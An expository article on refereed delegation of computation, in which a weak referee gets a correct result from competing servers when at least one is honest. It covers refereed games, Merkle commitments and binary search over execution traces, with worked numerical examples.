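# Refereed delegation of computation: getting a correct answer from competing servers when only one is honest

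## Delegating a computation to servers that may lie

Refereed delegation of computation lets a weak computer get the correct result of a large computation from powerful computers it does not trust. It sends the same task to two or more of them and gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest, even though it does not know which. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) named the model in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*. They built on refereed games, an older model from complexity theory in which two players with unlimited computing power argue opposite sides of a question before a judge with limited time. Engineers have since applied the idea to outsourced programs and neural network training, and proposals for debate between AI systems have much the same structure.

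The weak computer is called the referee (also "client" or "verifier"), and the strong ones are called servers ("provers" in the theoretical papers). An honest server runs the agreed program and follows the protocol, while a dishonest one may do anything.

Suppose the referee holds an input $x$ of length $n$ and needs $f(x)$, but the program for $f$ takes $T$ steps, more than the referee can run. Renting computers to run it is easy. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, a 2015 survey by Walfish and Blumberg, gives the example of a graduate student who rents a hundred computers for twelve hours for less than 200 dollars. It is harder to know whether the result is right. The provider may have misconfigured a machine, a disk may have corrupted the data, or an intruder may have changed the program, and the customer can't see any of this from outside. Some servers also give wrong answers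 on purpose. *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, by Setty, Blumberg and Walfish, mentions volunteer computing projects, which send scientific work to the public's idle machines and get wrong answers back from some volunteers.

### Why the obvious answers fall short

The referee could check an answer by running the program itself, but then delegating saves it no work. Rechecking a small random sample of the answers takes less work and catches errors if they are frequent, but it will probably miss the one wrong answer in a million that an attacker cares about. Trusted hardware, meaning a chip that signs a statement about which program it ran, avoids the second run but requires the referee to trust the chip's manufacturer.

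A majority vote relies on most of the servers being honest. If three out of five servers collude, they decide the result. Even when no server is malicious, voting helps only if failures are independent. Walfish and Blumberg point out that cloud providers tend to run the same hardware and software everywhere, so a bug that hits one copy may well hit them all. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich write in *VerSum* that a refereed delegation system has to deliver the correct result even if all servers disagree, which counting votes cannot guarantee.

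A server could instead attach a proof to its answer. *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (Kalai, 2018) requires that checking the proof take far less than $T$ steps, that producing it take at most time polynomial in $T$, and that a false statement pass only with very small probability. The natural candidate is an interactive proof, in which the verifier tosses coins to choose questions for the prover. However, if a verifier can check a statement in time $t$, then a machine with memory polynomial in $t$ can decide the statement without a prover. So a computation whose memory use grows in proportion to its running time has no interactive proof that is fast to check. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum found a practical interactive proof for computations that split well into parallel parts. The verifier's time grows with the number of parallel stages, and the prover's time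 stays polynomial in $T$.

Cryptography removes the restriction. Kalai describes a 1992 protocol by Joe Kilian in which the prover writes a long, redundant proof, commits to it with a hash function, and reveals only the few parts the verifier asks to see. The protocol takes four messages and works for any computation, provided the prover cannot break the hash function.

The remaining problem is how much work the server must do. The most convenient tools today are zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which run ordinary programs and output a short proof that the run was correct. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes how a zkVM runs a program one instruction at a time and records registers, memory and control signals in a table with one row per instruction. The zkVM then converts the table into a system of polynomial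 equations. For an "add" instruction, an equation forces the destination register to equal the sum of the two source registers modulo $2^{32}$. The proof shows that all the equations hold.

Proving an instruction therefore takes far more work than executing it. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, ran a small C compiler inside a zkVM and got a valid proof for each of 252 programs, but the machine had to record every instruction, register state and memory access. Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, tested two widely used zkVMs on 58 programs and found that native runs took milliseconds, while zkVM execution and proving took seconds to hours. They also note that zkVMs have to emulate floating-point arithmetic, on which neural networks depend, with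 extreme overhead. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, estimates in a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs* that the overhead is near one million times native execution without special hardware or hand-built shortcuts for common functions. The two estimates measure different things and the tools keep improving, but both are far above the factor of roughly two for a pair of servers that each run the program once.

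Single-server proofs have two advantages over refereed delegation. They need no honest server, and anyone can check them years later, even if every server has been switched off. But in 2011 Canetti, Riva and Rothblum wrote in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* that no existing solution was both general and practical, which is why they asked what a second server would add.

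### The definition

Take a referee $R$ and servers $S_1, \dots, S_k$, all of which know the program for $f$ and the input $x$. A protocol between them is a refereed delegation of $f$ with error $\varepsilon$ if, for every input $x$, every index $i$, and every strategy of the servers other than $S_i$,

$$\Pr\big(R \text{ outputs } f(x)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } S_i \text{ is honest.}$$

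The probability is over the coin tosses of the referee and of the honest server. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also require the referee's work to be at most quasi-linear in the input length $n$, meaning $n$ times some power of $\log n$. An honest server's work must be polynomial in the work needed to compute $f$.

The definition says "every index $i$" because the protocol has to work whichever server is honest, and the referee does not know which one is. The referee may never learn more than that some other server cheated. The limit on the referee's work is about as low as it could be, since reading the input already takes $n$ steps. The polynomial limit on the honest server's work is loose. A protocol in which that server needs $T^3$ steps meets the definition but would be useless in practice, so the working systems aim for close to $T$ steps.

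The definition also requires the referee to obtain the answer, which a proof system with a single prover does not. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) compares the two requirements. With one prover, the verifier must output either $f(x)$ or a special symbol meaning that the prover misbehaved, whereas with two competing provers, one of them honest, it must output $f(x)$. A lone dishonest server can always deny the referee the result by sending garbage, but in refereed delegation the honest server still supplies it.

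The definition gives no guarantee if no server is honest. In the simplest protocols, the referee accepts immediately if all the answers agree, so it will accept a wrong answer if every server returns it. The honest server also has to be reachable, and the computation has to be deterministic, because if two honest servers got different results from the same input, it would look to the referee as if one of them were lying.

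### Provers that must not talk to each other

The idea of using several provers against one another predates 2011. In a multi-prover interactive proof, which Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson defined in the late 1980s, the verifier questions two or more provers who cannot communicate with one another and checks their answers for consistency. Kalai explains that Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two provers suffice for any computation of $T$ steps. The verifier sends each prover one question, the lengths of the questions and answers are polylogarithmic in $T$ (a power of $\log T$), and the verifier's running time is $n$ times such a power.

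All the provers may lie in this model, but they must not coordinate while the protocol runs. If they can, the proof no longer guarantees a correct answer. Kalai considers this assumption unrealistic for cryptocurrencies, and too strong or at least expensive for cloud computing. Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues nevertheless studied the model's practical efficiency in *Verifiable computation using multiple provers* (2014). They did so because systems built on interactive proofs handle only a limited class of computations efficiently, while systems built on cryptographic arguments need a set-up so computationally heavy that it is worthwhile only over many runs.

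Refereed delegation instead assumes that at least one server is honest. The dishonest servers may share everything they know and plan every message together, so four out of five can collude without harm as long as the fifth is honest. A multi-prover proof of a true statement, by contrast, needs every prover to cooperate. If one of them answers nonsense, the consistency check fails and the verifier rejects without being able to tell which prover was at fault. In refereed delegation, the referee goes on to identify the server at fault.

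Whether it is safer to assume that at least one server is honest or that the servers never communicate depends on the setting. Two data centres of one company may well share a fault or an owner, so neither assumption is safe there. For servers from rival companies in different countries, the first assumption is much easier to believe. Some refereed protocols still partly isolate the provers. Kol and Raz give the verifier a private channel to each prover, so a dishonest prover cannot see what the verifier asks the honest one.

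### Hash functions and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. Since there are more inputs than outputs, some different inputs must share an output. Such a pair is called a collision, and the function is collision-resistant if no feasible computation can find one. Taking the remainder after division by 100 is a crude hash function, but it isn't collision-resistant because collisions are easy to find. For example, 7 and 107 both have remainder 7.

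With a collision-resistant hash a server can make a commitment: it sends a short value that binds it to a large piece of data, and it can later reveal parts of the data in a way the referee can check. The usual construction is a Merkle tree. Take a memory of four words, 5, 8, 2 and 7, and a toy hash that maps a pair $(a, b)$ to $3a + 7b + 1$ modulo 97. Hashing neighbours in pairs, and then hashing the results, gives

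```
          27
        /    \
      72      56
     /  \    /  \
    5    8  2    7
```

The root, 27, is the commitment. To open the third word, the server sends the value 2, its neighbour 7 and the hash 72 from the other half of the tree. The referee computes $3 \cdot 2 + 7 \cdot 7 + 1 = 56$, then $3 \cdot 72 + 7 \cdot 56 + 1 = 609$, which is 27 modulo 97. This matches the root, so the referee accepts. The opening contains one value per level, so for a billion words it takes about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

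Now let a dishonest server claim that the third word is 4. With the true neighbour 7 the calculation ends at 69 and the referee rejects. But this hash is weak, and a little algebra turns up a false neighbour, 20, for which $3 \cdot 4 + 7 \cdot 20 + 1$ is again 56 modulo 97. The forged opening passes. What the server has found is a collision between the pairs $(2, 7)$ and $(4, 20)$, and it could not have managed with less. Two openings of the same position to different values start apart and end at the same root, so somewhere on the way up two different pairs must hash to the same value. Forging an opening is therefore at least as hard as finding a collision. (Real trees use a hash such as SHA-256, and normally hash each leaf first.)

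### Configurations, traces and circuits

A configuration is the complete state of a computation at one step: memory, registers and position in the program. The execution trace is the sequence of configurations from the input to the output. Let a program add up the four words above. Its memory never changes, so the position and the running total describe each configuration. An honest server and one that misreads the third word as 4 produce these traces:

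| Step | Next word to read | Total, honest server | Total, dishonest server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | second | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | third | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | fourth | 15 | 17 |
| 4 | none | 22 | 24 |

The servers agree up to step 2 and disagree from step 3 on. To settle the dispute, the referee has to do one addition, which requires one word of memory. The referee can itself compute the Merkle root of the input at the start, and with a collision-resistant hash, only the value 2 opens correctly against that root. In a long trace, the referee uses binary search to find where the servers first disagree. It never needs to see a whole configuration, because a server can commit to gigabytes of memory with a single hash.

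Some protocols describe the computation as a Boolean circuit instead, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with no loops and no memory. The exclusive-or of two bits $a$ and $b$ is $(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b)$, which takes four gates. The size $s$ of a circuit is its number of gates, and the depth $d$ is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. An OR of eight bits takes seven two-input gates, whether they form a chain of depth 7 or a balanced tree of depth 3. Circuits of low depth parallelise well. Any program with a bounded running time unrolls into a circuit, and Walfish and Blumberg note that the circuit need not be much larger than the number of steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The referee does not have time to read a circuit that large, so these protocols often require a log-space uniform one, which a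 machine with very little memory can generate from a short description. The class NC consists of functions with circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth.

### Two kinds of soundness

Soundness means that cheating fails. It is statistical if cheating fails, except with small probability, no matter how much computing power the servers have. Suppose a server claims that two polynomials of degree at most 3, with coefficients modulo 101, are identical. The referee picks one of the 101 possible points at random and checks whether both polynomials have the same value there. Different polynomials of that degree agree on at most three points, so the referee accepts a false claim with probability at most 3/101, about 3 percent. Two independent tests reduce this to below a tenth of a percent. A faster computer does not help the server, because the server still cannot predict which point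 the referee will pick.

Computational soundness holds only against servers that cannot break some cryptographic assumption. Merkle trees provide only this kind of soundness, because a server with enough computing power could find a hash collision and open a leaf to any value it had prepared.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's work, presents two protocols. The first is computationally sound, requires only a collision-resistant hash family, and works for every efficiently computable function in a logarithmic number of rounds. The second is statistically sound and takes one round, but works only for log-space uniform NC circuits. Every one-round protocol then known for a single server was only computationally sound.

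## Refereed games, 1988 to 1997

The complexity theorists who developed refereed games wanted to know which yes-or-no questions a weak judge could settle by listening to two opposed players, however much computation the players needed. They were not trying to reduce anyone's computation, and they stated their answers as complexity classes.

The complexity class PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with memory polynomial in the input length $n$, however long it runs. The class EXP contains the questions it can answer in time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$. Every question in PSPACE is also in EXP, because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, and if it runs for longer than that, it must repeat one and will loop forever. Most researchers believe that EXP is the larger class.

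### Alternation as a contest

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), studied an imaginary machine that can have several possible next steps. A configuration at an existential branch leads to acceptance if at least one of its successors does, while one at a universal branch does so only if all of its successors do. They proved that with polynomial time such a machine answers exactly the questions in PSPACE, and with polynomial memory exactly those in EXP.

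Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes the polynomial-time machine as an argument between two players with unlimited computing power. The yes-player claims that the answer is yes and chooses at the existential branches, while the no-player claims that it is no and chooses at the universal ones. They take turns writing messages for polynomially many rounds, and then a polynomial-time referee reads the whole transcript and decides who won. The answer is yes exactly when the yes-player has a winning strategy.

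Suppose the yes-player picks a number $x$ from 1 to 3, the no-player picks a number $y$ from 1 to 3, and the yes-player wins if the numbers differ. Both players see every move, so the order of moves decides the game. If the no-player moves first, the yes-player can win by picking a number other than $y$, so "for every $y$ there is an $x$ different from it" is true. If the yes-player moves first, the no-player can win by copying $x$, so "there is an $x$ different from every $y$" is false.

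### The noisy oracle problem

The referee in a contest of this kind only applies the rules. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, presented at a cryptography conference in 1988, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) considered a verifier that has to decide whom to believe. The verifier is weak and consults an all-powerful oracle over a line that an adversary can tamper with. Some of the oracle's messages get through unaltered, but the verifier can't tell which. The paper treats this as essentially the same problem as consulting several all-powerful oracles, at least one of which is trustworthy. It gives the example of a court case in which two lawyers know every detail, the judge has little time, and only one of the lawyers benefits if the judge learns the facts.

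One honest oracle among liars is enough for the verifier to establish a negative answer. Suppose the verifier wants to know whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. If it can, the honest oracle sends a valid colouring, and the verifier checks it. If no valid colouring arrives, none exists. With a single untrusted prover, the verifier could not conclude this, because the prover might be withholding a valid colouring.

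For questions in PSPACE, Feige and colleagues used a board game that is as hard as anything in the class, so that the verifier can translate any PSPACE question into a position of that game. With two oracles, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends both oracles the starting position and asks who wins with best play. If they agree, it accepts their answer.
2. If they disagree, it asks the oracle that backs White for White's move, applies the move and sends the new position to the other oracle.
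3. That oracle replies for Black, and the two continue in turn. An oracle that fails to give a legal move loses.
4. When the game ends, the verifier believes the oracle whose side won.

The honest oracle has named the side that can force a win, and it can compute the winning moves, so it wins whatever the other oracle plays. The verifier needs only the rules of the game and uses no randomness, and the result is certain.

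The method extends to $n$ oracles of which $n-1$ may lie. The verifier picks two that disagree, makes them play, discards the loser and repeats until the remaining oracles agree. The honest oracle never loses, so it is never discarded, and the verifier needs at most $n-1$ games.

Feige and colleagues also proved that the verifier can decide only problems in PSPACE if all messages are public and the dishonest oracle sees the honest one's message before sending its own. This holds even if the verifier tosses coins in secret. The proof represents the possible conversations as a tree, with levels for the oracle arguing yes, the oracle arguing no and the verifier. Each leaf holds the number of coin sequences that fit the conversation and lead the verifier to answer yes. Working up from the leaves, each yes-oracle node takes the largest value among its children, each no-oracle node takes the smallest,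 and each verifier node takes the sum. A computer can evaluate the tree in polynomial memory because it can work through one path at a time, and each path is short enough to fit.

The assumption about who hears whom is essential. If the verifier knew that the honest oracle spoke last, it could settle any question. Each oracle would send one bit, and the verifier would answer yes if the bits differed. The honest oracle would see the other bit and choose its own to make the answer right. The paper left open whether a verifier with private channels to the oracles and secret coins could decide problems beyond PSPACE.

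### The refereed game

The model that emerged in the 1990s gives the referee those private lines. Gutoski (2005), in *Short Quantum Games*, defines it for a set $L$ of inputs with the answer yes. The referee is a randomised machine that runs in time polynomial in the length of the input $x$. It exchanges messages with a yes-player and a no-player, both of unlimited computing power, and neither player sees what passes between the referee and the other. At the end the referee accepts or rejects. Written with the usual success probability of $2/3$, the conditions are:

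- If $x \in L$, some strategy of the yes-player makes the referee accept with probability at least $2/3$, whatever the no-player does.
- If $x \notin L$, some strategy of the no-player makes the referee reject with probability at least $2/3$, whatever the yes-player does.

The number $2/3$ has no special importance, because the referee can play the game many times in succession and take the majority result. With 101 games, the chance of error falls from one in three to less than one in a thousand.

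The game of different numbers shows what private lines add. Each player now sends its number to the referee without seeing the other's. The yes-player can guarantee a win two times in three by picking at random, and the no-player can hold it to that by also picking at random, so the yes-player's chance under best play is exactly $2/3$. In public, it is either 1 or 0, depending on who speaks last. A referee with private lines can still run any public game by passing on every message. It can also run games in which a player must act without knowing what its opponent has done, and the winner of such a game can be harder to compute. When messages stay private, a liar also can't adjust its story to fit what the honest player says.

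The players also need randomness, because a player that always picks 2 loses to an opponent that knows its habit. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) therefore has the players use mixed strategies, in which each player draws its plan for the whole game at random before the game starts.

### Which questions the games can settle

In each round, the referee sends each player a message and the players reply. A player with perfect recall remembers everything it has sent and received.

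| Game | Questions it settles |
|---|---|
| Public messages, polynomially many rounds | PSPACE |
| Private messages, perfect recall, one round | PSPACE |
| Private messages, perfect recall, polynomially many rounds | EXP |
| Private messages, yes-player forgets, no-player has perfect recall | NEXP |

NEXP contains the questions whose yes-answers have exponentially long proofs that a machine can check in exponential time. It appears in the table because a player that forgets its earlier answers cannot keep a lie consistent with them.

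The result for many rounds took several years. Proving that these games can decide only problems in EXP requires a way to compute who wins in exponential time. Each game has polynomially many moves of polynomial length, so the tree of all possible games has at most exponential size. Daphne Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that finds the best strategy for a player with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the tree, so the winner can be computed in exponential time. Feigenbaum and colleagues then proved that the games can decide every problem in EXP, but under a weaker condition. The yes-player's chance of winning had to be at least $1/2$ if the answer was yes, and less than $1/2$ if it was no. Those two chances can be so close that no feasible number of repetitions would be enough to distinguish them.

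Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian closed the gap in *Making Games Short* (1997). In *Selected other publications*, Feige describes the problem as one where a limited referee gets conflicting advice from two unlimited experts and must decide which to believe. According to Gutoski, Feige and Kilian used a variant of arithmetization, which rewrites a logical statement about a computation as a statement about polynomials, to show that refereed games with the $2/3$ condition settle every question in EXP. The referee cannot read even one configuration of such a computation, because the memory may be exponentially large. Hash commitments don't help against players with unlimited computing power, so the referee has to rely on asking random questions and keeping them private.

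They also proved that one-round games can decide every problem in PSPACE and no others. It is surprising that one round is enough, because the known single-prover interactive proof for PSPACE takes many. In each round of that proof, the prover sends a polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number. The prover must send the polynomial first, because a prover that already had the number could choose a false polynomial with the right value at that point.

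With two players, the referee can send the random numbers privately instead of revealing them in order. It draws them all at once, sends one player the first $k$ and the other the first $k+1$, and tells neither which list is longer. Each player answers for the list it received. A dishonest player starts with a false claim, but its answers have to be true by the end of the sequence, where the referee can compute the value itself. The answers must switch from false to true somewhere in between, and the player doesn't know which step the referee is comparing. This gives the referee a slightly better than even chance of identifying the liar, and it can raise that chance as high as it likes by playing many copies of the game in the same round. The one-round protocol for delegation builds on this game.

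Feigenbaum reports work with Condon, Lund and Shor in which the players in a public debate encode their messages so that the referee needs to read only a constant number of bits, chosen with about $\log n$ coin tosses. The referee can still decide every problem in PSPACE. In September, Gezer (2026) proved in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* that every problem solvable in polynomial time has public debates that a referee with constant memory can judge with a constant number of private coin tosses. The error can be as small as desired, even if a debate that never ends counts as an error.

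### Why this did not yet solve delegation

By 1997, a referee could in principle get the right answer to any question in EXP from two experts, one of them honest, but this was of little use to someone with a long program to run.

One obstacle to using refereed games for practical delegation is the amount of work the honest player may have to do. The definition requires that a winning strategy exist but doesn't limit the effort of finding or following it. Feigenbaum notes that a complete plan for the game has exponential size, and that a mixed strategy can have doubly exponential size. In the interactive proof for PSPACE, the honest prover's polynomials are sums over all settings of a list of binary variables. With 100 variables, each sum has about $10^{30}$ terms, and the general protocol prescribes it even if the original question has a quick answer. For delegation to be practical, an honest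 server must be able to prove its answer with roughly the work of running the program.

The referee is also too strong. Polynomial time separates feasible questions from infeasible ones, but people delegate computations that are feasible and just take a lot of work. Every question that a computer can answer in polynomial time has a trivial refereed game in which the referee ignores both players and works out the answer itself. Even a protocol that does use the players can be worthless. If the input has $n$ = 1,000,000 symbols and the program takes $n^2$ steps, a referee that needs $n^3$ steps does a million times as much work as running the program. Delegation needs a referee that does little more than read its input, and the class results do not distinguish that referee from one that takes $n^3$ steps.

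A refereed game also differs from delegation in that it has two players with fixed, opposite sides and a yes-or-no question, while a customer may hire five servers and get back five different numbers or files. The elimination method of 1988 carries over, since the referee can set any two servers that disagree against each other. But each match has to take little computation and start from a disagreement over a long output instead of a single bit.

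These demands favor using the execution trace as evidence, because an honest server already has it after running the program. The server can answer questions about any step without searching for a winning move.

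## Committed traces and binary search, 2011

In October 2011, Canetti and colleagues published a protocol in which two servers that disagree compare their execution traces until they find a single step where they differ. The referee then executes that step to see which server got it wrong. This is the protocol from *Refereed delegation of computation* that needs only collision-resistant hashing and a logarithmic number of rounds.

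Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, use nearly the same game to settle disputes on the Ethereum blockchain. They credit the game to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum and say they later discovered it independently.

### Fixing the computation in advance

The referee and the servers must agree beforehand on what counts as one step, and each step must have exactly one possible outcome. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, restate the protocol for a deterministic, self-contained machine. If $S_i$ is the configuration after $i$ steps, then

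$$S_{i+1} = \text{STEP}(S_i),$$

and the initial configuration $S_0$, which contains the program and the input, determines everything that follows. The program can't read a clock or fetch a web page while it runs. If it needs random numbers, the referee has to supply a seed as part of the input.

Two servers may also disagree about when the program stops. Nehab and Teixeira handle this by keeping a halted machine in the same state, so that $\text{STEP}(S_t) = S_t$ and every trace can be extended to the same length. Van den Hooff and colleagues describe a version that searches only up to the end of the shorter run. If the servers still agree on the configuration at that point, they disagree only about whether the machine has halted, and the referee can settle this by inspecting the configuration.

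The referee computes the commitment to $S_0$ itself. This takes little computation even if the machine has a large memory, because most of the memory starts as zeros. All blocks of zeros of the same size have the same hash, so the referee needs only one hash per level of the Merkle tree for the empty part. If the program and input fill 1,000 words of a memory of 33 million, the referee computes roughly 2,000 hashes instead of 67 million.

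The theorem requires the referee to pick a hash function at random from a family and announce it at the start. Every fixed hash function has collisions, and in principle someone could already know one. Picking the function at random prevents this. In practice everyone uses a standard function such as SHA-256.

### The protocol

With two servers, A and B, and a program that takes $T$ steps, the protocol runs as follows:

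1. The referee sends both servers the program and the input. Each server runs the program and returns its result, together with a commitment to its final configuration.
2. If the results are equal, the referee accepts them and stops.
3. If they differ, the referee notes that the servers agree at step $\ell = 0$ and disagree at step $u = T$.
4. It asks both servers for a commitment to their configuration at the midpoint between $\ell$ and $u$, rounded down. If the two commitments are equal, the midpoint becomes the new $\ell$. Otherwise it becomes the new $u$.
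5. The referee repeats this until $\ell$ and $u$ are neighbours. It now has a step $m$ on which the servers agree and a step $m+1$ on which they don't.
6. It asks server A to open the few memory cells that the machine reads or writes between steps $m$ and $m+1$, and checks them against the agreed commitment.
7. It executes the step and computes the commitment to the new configuration. If this equals what A sent for step $m+1$, then B lied and the referee outputs A's result. If it doesn't, or if A's openings fail the check, then A lied and the referee outputs B's result.

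The referee can equally well put the question in item 6 to B, because an honest server can always supply openings that pass the check and a dishonest one cannot make a false step pass. However, if A fails, the referee accepts B's result although B has shown nothing. Only the assumption that one of the two is honest justifies this.

The final commitment in item 1 ties a server's result to its trace. Without it, B could report a false result and then answer every query truthfully, and the referee would never find a step on which the servers disagree. So each server also opens the memory cells that hold the result. If both send the same final commitment but different results, at least one server's opening must fail, and that server loses at once.

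A server that doesn't reply must also lose, or a liar could stall the search forever. Teutsch and Reitwießner set a deadline for every message, and whoever misses it loses the dispute immediately. The deadline has to be long enough for an honest server to recompute the configuration it is asked about.

The servers may read each other's messages, so the referee does not need the private channels that the refereed games of the 1990s relied on. Ye, Misra and colleagues (2022) call this property "full-information" in *Specular*. The referee has no secrets, because anyone can work out its next question from the previous answers. A dishonest server that waits to see the honest server's commitment can decide whether to match it, and so steer the search to a step of its choice, but the referee will still execute that step.

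### Sixteen steps by hand

Take a program that replaces $x$ by $x^2 + 1$ modulo 101 and starts from 2. Server A is honest, and in 16 steps it gets

2, 5, 26, 71, 93, 65, 85, 55, 97, 17, 88, 69, 15, 24, 72, 34, 46,

where the first number is the configuration at step 0. Server B has the same numbers up to step 10, but reports 70 instead of 69 at step 11. It then applies the rule correctly to its wrong number and gets 53, 83, 22, 81 and 98.

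The servers return different results, 46 and 98, so the referee starts the search. Each configuration here is a single number, so the servers can send it without hashing.

| Query | Step | Server A | Server B | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 97 | 97 | steps 8 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 53 | steps 8 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 88 | 88 | steps 10 to 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 69 | 70 | steps 10 to 11 |

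Both servers report 88 as the number at step 10. The referee computes $88^2 + 1 = 7745$, which is $76 \cdot 101 + 69$, so the number at step 11 is 69 and B lied. The referee outputs A's answer, 46, after computing one of the sixteen steps. It does not need to check any step before the tenth, or the five later steps that B computed correctly.

B might try to hide its error by changing its answers during the search. Suppose it answers the second query with the true value, 15. The servers now agree at step 12, so the referee searches between steps 12 and 16. It asks about step 14, where A says 72. If B says 22, the referee asks about step 13, where A says 24. If B also says 24, it is claiming that 24 leads to 22, but $24^2 + 1 = 577$, which is 72 modulo 101. If B instead says 83, it is claiming that 15 leads to 83, which is also false. B has already committed to 98 at the end, and no sequence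 of correct steps leads there from a true value, so B must break the rule at some step, though it can choose which one.

For the same reason, the step the referee finds may not be the first on which the servers differ. A server could report false values from step 3 to step 7, report the true value at step 8, and go wrong again at step 11. The first query would show agreement at step 8, and the referee would never learn of the earlier lies, but one false step is enough to identify the liar.

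### Committing to a configuration

For a real program, each server builds a Merkle tree over the memory and adds the control state, which is the registers, the position in the program and anything else outside memory. Nabi's *Verifiable Computation using Smart Contracts* (2020) calls the result a "reduced configuration". For a Turing machine, it consists of the machine's internal state, the head position, the symbol under the head and the Merkle root of the tape. A server can hash the control state and the root together and send only one short value. Nehab and Teixeira instead put the registers into the tree with the memory, which makes the root the whole commitment.

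For the binary search alone, a plain hash of the entire configuration would work just as well as a Merkle tree. The referee only checks whether two hashes are equal, and equal hashes mean equal configurations unless someone has found a collision. The tree is needed at the last step, when the server must open one word of memory. With a plain hash, the server would have to send the whole memory and the referee would have to hash it. With a tree, the server sends one sibling hash per level. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (2026) finds that Merkle trees keep the verifier's work to a minimum in a model that treats the hash as an ideal random function.

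Two servers with the same configuration must produce exactly the same commitment, because otherwise the referee would see a disagreement where there is none. The servers therefore have to lay out the memory and build the tree identically, byte for byte. They also cannot mix in a random number, as senders do in most cryptographic protocols to stop anyone from guessing the contents, so the commitment binds the server but does not hide the configuration.

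A server keeps a copy of the configuration at the lower end of the disputed interval and runs the program forward from there to the midpoint, so it does not have to store all the configurations. In the example, B and A would each keep the configuration of step 8 after the first query, run four steps from it to answer the second, and run two steps from the same copy to answer the third.

### Executing the disputed step

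At the end of the search, the referee has a commitment that the servers agree on and two different commitments for the next step. It must determine which of the two is right without ever having seen the memory.

Nehab and Teixeira describe the server's evidence as an access log, with one entry for each time the machine reads or writes a word during the step. Each entry gives the type of access, the address, the word stored there beforehand, and the sibling hashes on the path from that word to the root. The referee runs the machine's ordinary logic. At each memory access, it takes the next entry and checks that the type of access is the one it needs, that the address is the one it has just worked out, and that the word and its siblings hash to the current root.

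If the machine reads the word, the root stays the same and the referee continues with the value. If the machine writes, the referee replaces the old word with the new one and recomputes the hashes up the tree, using the same siblings, to get the new root.

The small tree from the first section can serve as an example. The memory holds 5, 8, 2 and 7, the toy hash maps $(a, b)$ to $3a + 7b + 1$ modulo 97, and the root is 27. Let the disputed step be an instruction that adds the first word to the third. The server sends three entries:

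- It reads the first word, 5, with siblings 8 and 56. The referee computes $3 \cdot 5 + 7 \cdot 8 + 1 = 72$ and then $3 \cdot 72 + 7 \cdot 56 + 1 = 609$, which is 27 modulo 97.
- It reads the third word, 2, with siblings 7 and 72. This gives 56 and then 27 again.
- It writes to the third word, whose old value is 2, with the same siblings 7 and 72. The referee works out that the new value is $5 + 2 = 7$. It computes $3 \cdot 7 + 7 \cdot 7 + 1 = 71$ and then $3 \cdot 72 + 7 \cdot 71 + 1 = 714$, which is 35 modulo 97.

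The new tree is

```
          35
        /    \
      72      71
     /  \    /  \
    5    8  7    7
```

and the server that committed to 35 is right. Apart from the word itself, only two values have changed: 56 has become 71 and 27 has become 35. The left half of the tree still has the hash 72, because nothing below it changed. In any Merkle tree a node depends only on the leaves beneath it, so changing one leaf affects the nodes on the path from that leaf to the root and no others. The siblings that prove the old value are therefore all the referee needs to compute the new root. In a tree over $2^{25}$ words, about 33 million, one write changes 26 nodes, counting the hash of the word itself, out of about 67 million.

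Before a write, the referee has to check the old value, even if the instruction overwrites it without using it, because the check shows that the siblings are genuine. Without it, the server could send 9 in place of the neighbouring word 7, and the new root would commit to a memory in which the fourth word had also changed. The check catches this because the old value 2 and the false neighbour 9 give 70 and then 28, which isn't the agreed root.

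### Turing machines and random-access machines

Canetti and colleagues describe the protocol for Turing machines, but it can be adapted to other models of computation. Their prototype, Quin, adapts it to the x86 processors of ordinary PCs. The search is the same for each model, but the referee needs to see a different set of cells at the end.

A Turing machine has a tape and a head that stands on one cell. In each step the machine looks up its internal state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the new state, and whether the head moves left or right. The referee therefore knows in advance which cells to check. With Nabi's reduced configuration, it can check a step by opening the cell under the head, looking up the rule, writing the new symbol and recomputing the root, and then opening the neighbouring cell to which the head moves. The new state,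 the new position, the symbol found there and the new root make up the next reduced configuration.

Teutsch and Reitwießner have the server open cells in the configurations before and after the step. In each one, the server reveals the machine state, the head position, the cell under the head and the neighbours on both sides, so the referee can check whether the machine followed its rule near the head. The referee must also make sure that the rest of the tape stayed the same, because a server could follow the rule correctly and alter a distant cell in the same step. Recomputing the root from the old siblings ensures this without a separate check.

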